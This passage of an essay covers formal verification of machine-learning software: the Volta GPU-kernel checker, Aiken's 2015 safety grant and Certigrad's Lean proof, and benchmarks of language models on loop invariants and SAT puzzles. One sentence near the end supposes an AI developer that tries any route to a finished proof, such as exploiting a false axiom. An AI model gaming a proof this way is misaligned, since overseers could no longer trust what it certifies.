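Tests are especially weak evidence that GPU code is correct. Thousands of threads run at once, and a race between them may show up only rarely. Optimized kernels also do arithmetic in a different order, which changes the rounding, so testers have to allow small differences that can hide real bugs. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, the first equivalence checker for such programs. Volta can help make kernels more reliable by establishing that a faster kernel still computes what the slower one did. It may also speed up capability work by making code written by language models less risky to use.

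Volta runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers, so each output is a formula. It runs each thread in turn until the thread reaches a *barrier*, a point where threads wait for one another. It records every use of memory and reports a race if two threads use the same location with no barrier between them and at least one of them writes to it. Volta needs to try only one of the enormous number of orders in which the threads could run, because Driscoll and colleagues proved that if one order shows no race and no deadlock, every order gives the same formulas. They checked the central step of the proof in the proof assistant Agda.

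The last step is to compare the formulas. Softmax, a part of the attention calculation in language models, turns numbers into positive shares that add up to one. For two numbers x₁ and x₂, the first share is

exp(x₁) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂))

A faster kernel may first subtract the larger number, M, from both, which gives

exp(x₁ − M) / (exp(x₁ − M) + exp(x₂ − M))

Every term in the second formula contains the factor exp(−M), which cancels and leaves the first formula. Volta does this kind of algebra automatically. The FlashAttention kernels are fast versions of attention that rely on this rearrangement, and Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, could not do the algebra for them.

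Volta took less than three minutes on each pair of kernels. It verified a convolution kernel that a language model had produced in 13 rounds of optimization, and three matrix-multiplication kernels from Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial because they relied on groups of threads staying in step without explicit barriers, which NVIDIA's later software no longer guaranteed.

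Volta's proof treats the values in the calculation as exact real numbers, so it would miss the kind of overflow that broke the midpoint function. For example, Volta counts the two softmax formulas as equivalent, even though only the first fails on an input of 100, because exp(100) is too large for an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number. Volta also checks only one block of threads, on the assumption that the others behave alike. It accepts only kernels whose array sizes, memory addresses and branches are known in advance, which excludes the sorting that some language models use to select among their parts. It also could not have checked all of Astra's output, because one of those three kernels takes a square root, which Volta does not support.

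## Why did he receive an AI safety grant in 2015, and what came of it?

### The 2015 programme

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. Research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, and Elon Musk then pledged $10 million for such research. That summer the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contributed $1,186,000 to the programme. Several teams wanted AI systems to learn human preferences by watching people, one studied human control of autonomous weapons, and another asked how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values.

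Aiken's project was about software errors. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems* lists him as primary investigator and gives the recommended amount as $100,813, about 1.4 percent of the total. The institute planned to fund teams for up to three years, and the award would come to roughly $34,000 a year over that period. Open Philanthropy said that many of the projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, which it thought was less than the cost of one graduate student.

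### The argument for proofs

The project summary opens with the statement that the future risks of AI are "extremely hard to characterize". Aiken therefore argued from features he thought any AI system was likely to have, whatever the risks turned out to be. He described these features in a short abstract dated May 7 (Aiken, 2015).

Aiken's first premise is that AI systems will involve a lot of complex software. The second is that this software will depend on advanced mathematics, both to make it work and to explain why it should. Someone who can read the code but doesn't know the mathematics cannot tell whether it is right. The third, and least obvious, is that AI software will "seem to degrade gracefully" when it contains errors. An ordinary program with a bug often crashes or prints nonsense, but a learning program may just learn a little less well.

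Training changes a model's parameters to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly it is doing. To decide which way to change them, the program computes the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Suppose, for example, that a model has one parameter, θ, and its loss is θ². The gradient is 2θ, but the programmer forgets the 2, so at θ = 3 the code returns 3 instead of 6. Training still moves θ toward zero, the right answer, but each step is half as long as it should be. The programmer sees slow progress and probably blames the step size.

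Aiken concluded from these premises that such systems are "all but impossible to verify empirically". He proposed that developers state the desired mathematical properties formally, prove that the code has them, and keep the proofs as part of the software. Anyone who later changed the code would have to update the proof too, and a proof that no longer worked would point to the problem.

To show that this was feasible, he promised to certify programs for *probabilistic inference*, which means updating beliefs when new evidence arrives. If 1 percent of people have an infection, and a test detects 90 percent of infections but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people, then someone who tests positive has about a 15 percent chance of being infected. A faulty program might return 20 percent, and nobody would notice without redoing the calculation. Real models can have thousands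 of linked variables, which makes redoing the calculation infeasible.

Aiken named four algorithms. The junction tree algorithm computes such probabilities exactly. Gibbs sampling draws random samples that approach the right distribution in the long run. Mean field searches a simpler family of distributions for the best approximation, and loopy belief propagation passes messages between neighbouring variables until the messages stop changing, though they may never do so. "Correct" means something different for each algorithm, so each proof would need a different area of mathematics, and Aiken planned to build a library of that mathematics.

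The proposal is limited evidence of what Aiken thought about AI risk more broadly. It is about implementation errors and takes no position on superintelligence or on whether people might lose control of AI, so many people who doubted those dangers could have agreed with all of it.

### Certigrad

*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017), the paper that came out of the programme, presented Certigrad, a system for training models, and a machine-checked proof that it computes gradients correctly. Selsam, Liang and Dill described their work as the first use of formal proof in developing machine-learning systems.

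The paper cites a real case of the difficulty Aiken described. Users of Theano, a machine-learning library that had been under development for almost a decade, reported a model whose loss kept diverging in the middle of training. The developers agreed that an implementation error was the likely cause only after running experiments and comparing other systems, and they had still not found the error when the paper appeared. Anybody could see the loss diverge, but noisy data, a poor choice of model or numerical trouble can produce the same symptom, so developers are slow to suspect the code.

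Selsam and colleagues wrote Certigrad in the proof assistant Lean. Their introductory example is the softplus function, log(1 + exp(x)). A programmer who needs its gradient writes

```
1 / (1 + exp(x))
```

and asks Lean to help prove that this is the gradient of softplus for every x. After the programmer tells Lean to apply the usual rules of calculus, what remains to be proved is

```
1 / (1 + exp(x)) = exp(x) / (1 + exp(x))
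```

This is false for almost every x, so the proof fails. The right-hand side is also the correct formula, so the failed proof shows how to fix the code. Testing the original code only at x = 0 would not have revealed the error, because both formulas give 0.5 there. At x = 2, the wrong formula gives about 0.12 and the right one about 0.88.

The softplus example makes the method look slightly more useful than it is, because a simple test also catches this bug. Raising x from 2 to 2.01 raises softplus by about 0.0088, a rate of 0.88, which shows that the formula is wrong. Certigrad handles programs that use random numbers, which are much harder to test.

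It works on *stochastic computation graphs*, which are networks of calculations in which some nodes produce random values. The loss is then an average over all the values that might come up. Training can't compute that average directly, so it runs the graph once, computes a gradient from that run, and relies on the errors cancelling out over many runs. They cancel only if the gradients are *unbiased*, which means that their average equals the true gradient. Certigrad's main theorem states that they are:

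E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇ E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is the graph, θ its parameter and X the values at the nodes in one run. The procedure bprop computes a gradient from that run, and cost adds up the losses. E is the average over all possible runs, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ.

For example, suppose a graph computes x = θ + ε, where ε is random noise with average 0 and variance 1, and the cost is x². The average cost is θ² + 1, so the true gradient at θ = 3 is 6. On each run, the procedure returns 2x, which is 6.8 if ε is 0.4 and 3.8 if ε is −1.1, but the average over all runs is exactly 6. The noise would make it hard to detect a bug that shifted this average slightly. If the noise were 100 times as large as the shift, it would take about 40,000 runs for the shift to reach twice the statistical error. The theorem guarantees that the average equals the true gradient for every graph that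 meets its conditions.

Selsam and colleagues used the proof to guide the programming. They began with a procedure that always returned zero, and used the places where the proof got stuck to work out what the code had to do next. They then wrote a faster version and tried to prove it equivalent to the first. The faster code was short and simple, but they found two mistakes in it through the proof. They also found gaps in the specification. For instance, the theorem is false if two nodes of a graph have the same identifier, so the final statement requires that they differ. Before relying on the theorem for a particular model, a user has to prove that the model meets such conditions. The three researchers wrote a program that does this automatically in ordinary cases.

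They tested the speed by training a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, on images of handwritten digits. On two processor cores, the loss fell at the same rate as in Google's TensorFlow, and each pass through the data took 7 percent longer. The proof does not slow training, because Lean checks it once during development. The comparison used one small network and no GPUs, so it is weak evidence of how the speeds would compare at the scale of a modern language model.

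Certigrad's proof, like Volta's for GPU kernels, treats numbers as exact, but the running program rounds them. Certigrad spends most of its computing time on matrix operations. For these it calls Eigen, a fast library that nobody on the project had verified, so any bug in Eigen is also a bug in Certigrad.

Selsam and colleagues also assumed the standard facts about real numbers, integrals and basic random distributions as axioms. A single false axiom can invalidate the whole proof. For example, the rule x/x = 1, without the condition that x is not zero, leads in a few steps to 0 = 1, and from there to a "proof" of any statement. The first draft of Certigrad deliberately left out some conditions of this kind to save work. Adding them later required two more conditions in the theorem but no changes to the code.

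### Whose result was it?

Aiken is not an author of the Certigrad paper, nor is he among the nine people thanked in its acknowledgments. The acknowledgments credit Future of Life Institute grant 2016-158712 without naming the holder. Percy Liang, a co-author, had his own grant from the same programme, so the paper alone doesn't show whose grant funded the work.

The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* lists one publication under Aiken's name, Certigrad, and two other papers under Liang's. The institute's *2016 Annual Report* lists nothing under Aiken's name. Certigrad can therefore fairly be called the reported output of Aiken's grant, but the evidence doesn't show that it was his research, because none of these documents describes any part he played in it.

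The grant may also have supported a second paper, *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), which Aiken did not write either. It credits grant 2017-158712. The last six digits are the same, and Open Philanthropy noted that the institute issued most of its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, so the two numbers may belong to successive years of one award. The paper describes NeuroSAT, a neural network that learned to search for solutions to SAT problems after being told during training only whether each problem had one. It solved more than 70 percent of the solvable test problems with 40 variables, but was far less reliable than ordinary SAT solvers. The result bears on whether neural networks can reason precisely, but the paper does not verify any AI software.

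Certigrad keeps the proposal's method, but Selsam and colleagues certified none of the four algorithms listed there. The closest they came was the variational autoencoder, whose training is a form of approximate inference related to mean field. They did build a mathematics library, but it assumes the basic facts without proving them. Working on gradients instead probably made the result more useful, since nearly all of modern machine learning depends on them.

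### What correct code leaves open

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients need the most care, and uses past spending as the measure of need. Patients who could never afford treatment will look healthy. Certigrad would compute the gradients for this objective correctly, and the model would still learn the wrong thing without any implementation error. A trained model's behaviour depends on its data and objective as well as its code, and a proof about the code doesn't show that the data or objective is right.

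*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which argues for extending proof to the behaviour of AI systems, says that a guarantee needs three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to certify that the system meets that specification. For Certigrad, only the verification was difficult, because the gradient already has an exact definition and the only "world" in the theorem is the graph itself. Harm to a patient has no comparable definition, and a proof that relies on a poor model of a hospital would not protect anyone in the real one.

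The best defense of Aiken's approach is that every other safety measure also runs on code. If developers add a penalty for dangerous answers and get its sign wrong, training will reward those answers. If the program that scores a safety test has a bug, they may trust an unsafe model. This is a good reason to verify small, widely shared pieces of software, such as the code that computes gradients, but a weaker reason to prioritize verification over work on objectives and data.

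Open Philanthropy reviewed the whole programme after a year and a half and said it had become more concerned about proposals that address AI safety in name but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. It did not name any project or link the remark to Aiken. His grant could raise the same concern, because it funded a verification researcher to do verification. But Open Philanthropy contrasted such proposals with attempts to solve open problems in "AI control or reliability", and proving a training system correct was an open problem in reliability.

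The more practical objection was the extra work. Selsam and colleagues admitted that their method had substantially increased the total work, although they found it less mentally taxing. By 2026 language models were doing some of this work. In an account published by the Future of Life Institute, a programmer describes verifying the code that generates RSA encryption keys in Go's standard library. Anthropic's Claude Code tried several times to adapt an existing proof and failed. The failures led the programmer to a mismatch between the code and its specification, much as the stuck proof had exposed the softplus error. Once the code was fixed, the proof succeeded. The programmer says that tools such as Lean, and Gobra, a verifier for Go, make both people and AI far more productive because their error messages show what to fix next. This is one person's experience and includes no timings, but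 the explanation is plausible.

The author of a formal proof also doesn't need to be trustworthy, because the proof assistant checks every step. The statement being proved and the axioms behind it still need careful checking. Selsam and colleagues thought a well-meaning developer was very unlikely to exploit a false axiom by accident, but that is less reassuring when the developer is a program that will try any route to a finished proof.

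### Testing language models on logic

Aiken later studied how well language models can do this kind of reasoning. *INVBENCH* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), on which Aiken was the last author, tested them on *loop invariants*, facts that stay true each time a program goes round a loop. Suppose x starts at 3 and grows by 7 on each pass, and the task is to prove that x never equals 145. The invariant "x is positive" is true but doesn't rule out 145, whereas "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" does, because 145 leaves remainder 5. Finding good invariants is one of the oldest difficulties in program verification, and no algorithm can do it for every program.

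In their setup, a language model proposes an invariant, and a conventional verifier, UAutomizer, checks whether it is true and whether it is enough to prove the goal. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a false proof. STOKE had also separated proposing from checking, but it used random edits instead of a language model.

The suggestions seldom helped much. On 113 problems that UAutomizer could solve alone within 30 seconds, OpenAI's o3 did best of seven models. It gave a correct invariant for 39.8 percent and sped up the proof for 28.3 percent, but the average gain over all the problems was only 9 percent. On 113 harder problems, o3 gave correct invariants for 29.2 percent and sped up none of the proofs. The open model gpt-oss-120b made one hard proof almost 30 times as fast. After additional training on 3,589 examples, Qwen3-Coder-480B sped up the proofs for 29.2 percent of the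 easy problems, compared with 8 percent before.

Wei and colleagues also found that existing verifiers built around language models had no significant advantage over UAutomizer. The comparison was biased towards UAutomizer, because the benchmark contains only problems that UAutomizer had already solved within ten minutes. They then tried 50 problems that UAutomizer had failed to solve in that time, and LEMUR, one of the language-model verifiers, solved 12.

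*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025), again with Aiken as last author, turned SAT formulas into 2,100 puzzles in plain English. In a short one, the conditions might be that Carol plays rock, Bob plays jazz if Carol plays rock, Alice plays jazz if Bob does, and Alice does not play jazz. These conditions cannot all be true, so the right answer is that no arrangement works. The models had to answer without calling a solver.

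OpenAI's o4-mini had the best overall score, 89.4 percent, but got only 65.0 percent on the hardest puzzles with no solution, where guessing would get 50. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.6 percent on the same puzzles, although the abstract presents o4-mini's score as the limit of "even the strongest model". DeepSeek-R1 did worse than o4-mini on hard puzzles that had a solution, and the two were almost level on hard puzzles overall. Some models answered that most puzzles had a solution. GPT-4o was right on 81.1 percent of the hard puzzles with a solution and 18.9 percent of those without, which averages 50 percent, the same as guessing.

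A correct answer also didn't guarantee correct reasoning. o4-mini correctly identified 95.0 percent of the solvable puzzles as solvable but produced a valid solution for only 73.2 percent, according to a grading model that agreed with human checkers in 93 percent of sampled cases. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) later found that reasoning models such as GPT-5 were better than general-purpose models at recognising formulas with no solution, but that they too got worse as the formulas grew. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores show what models could do in 2025, not the limit of what they can do. A model can also pass the formula to a SAT solver, which solves puzzles of this size almost instantly.
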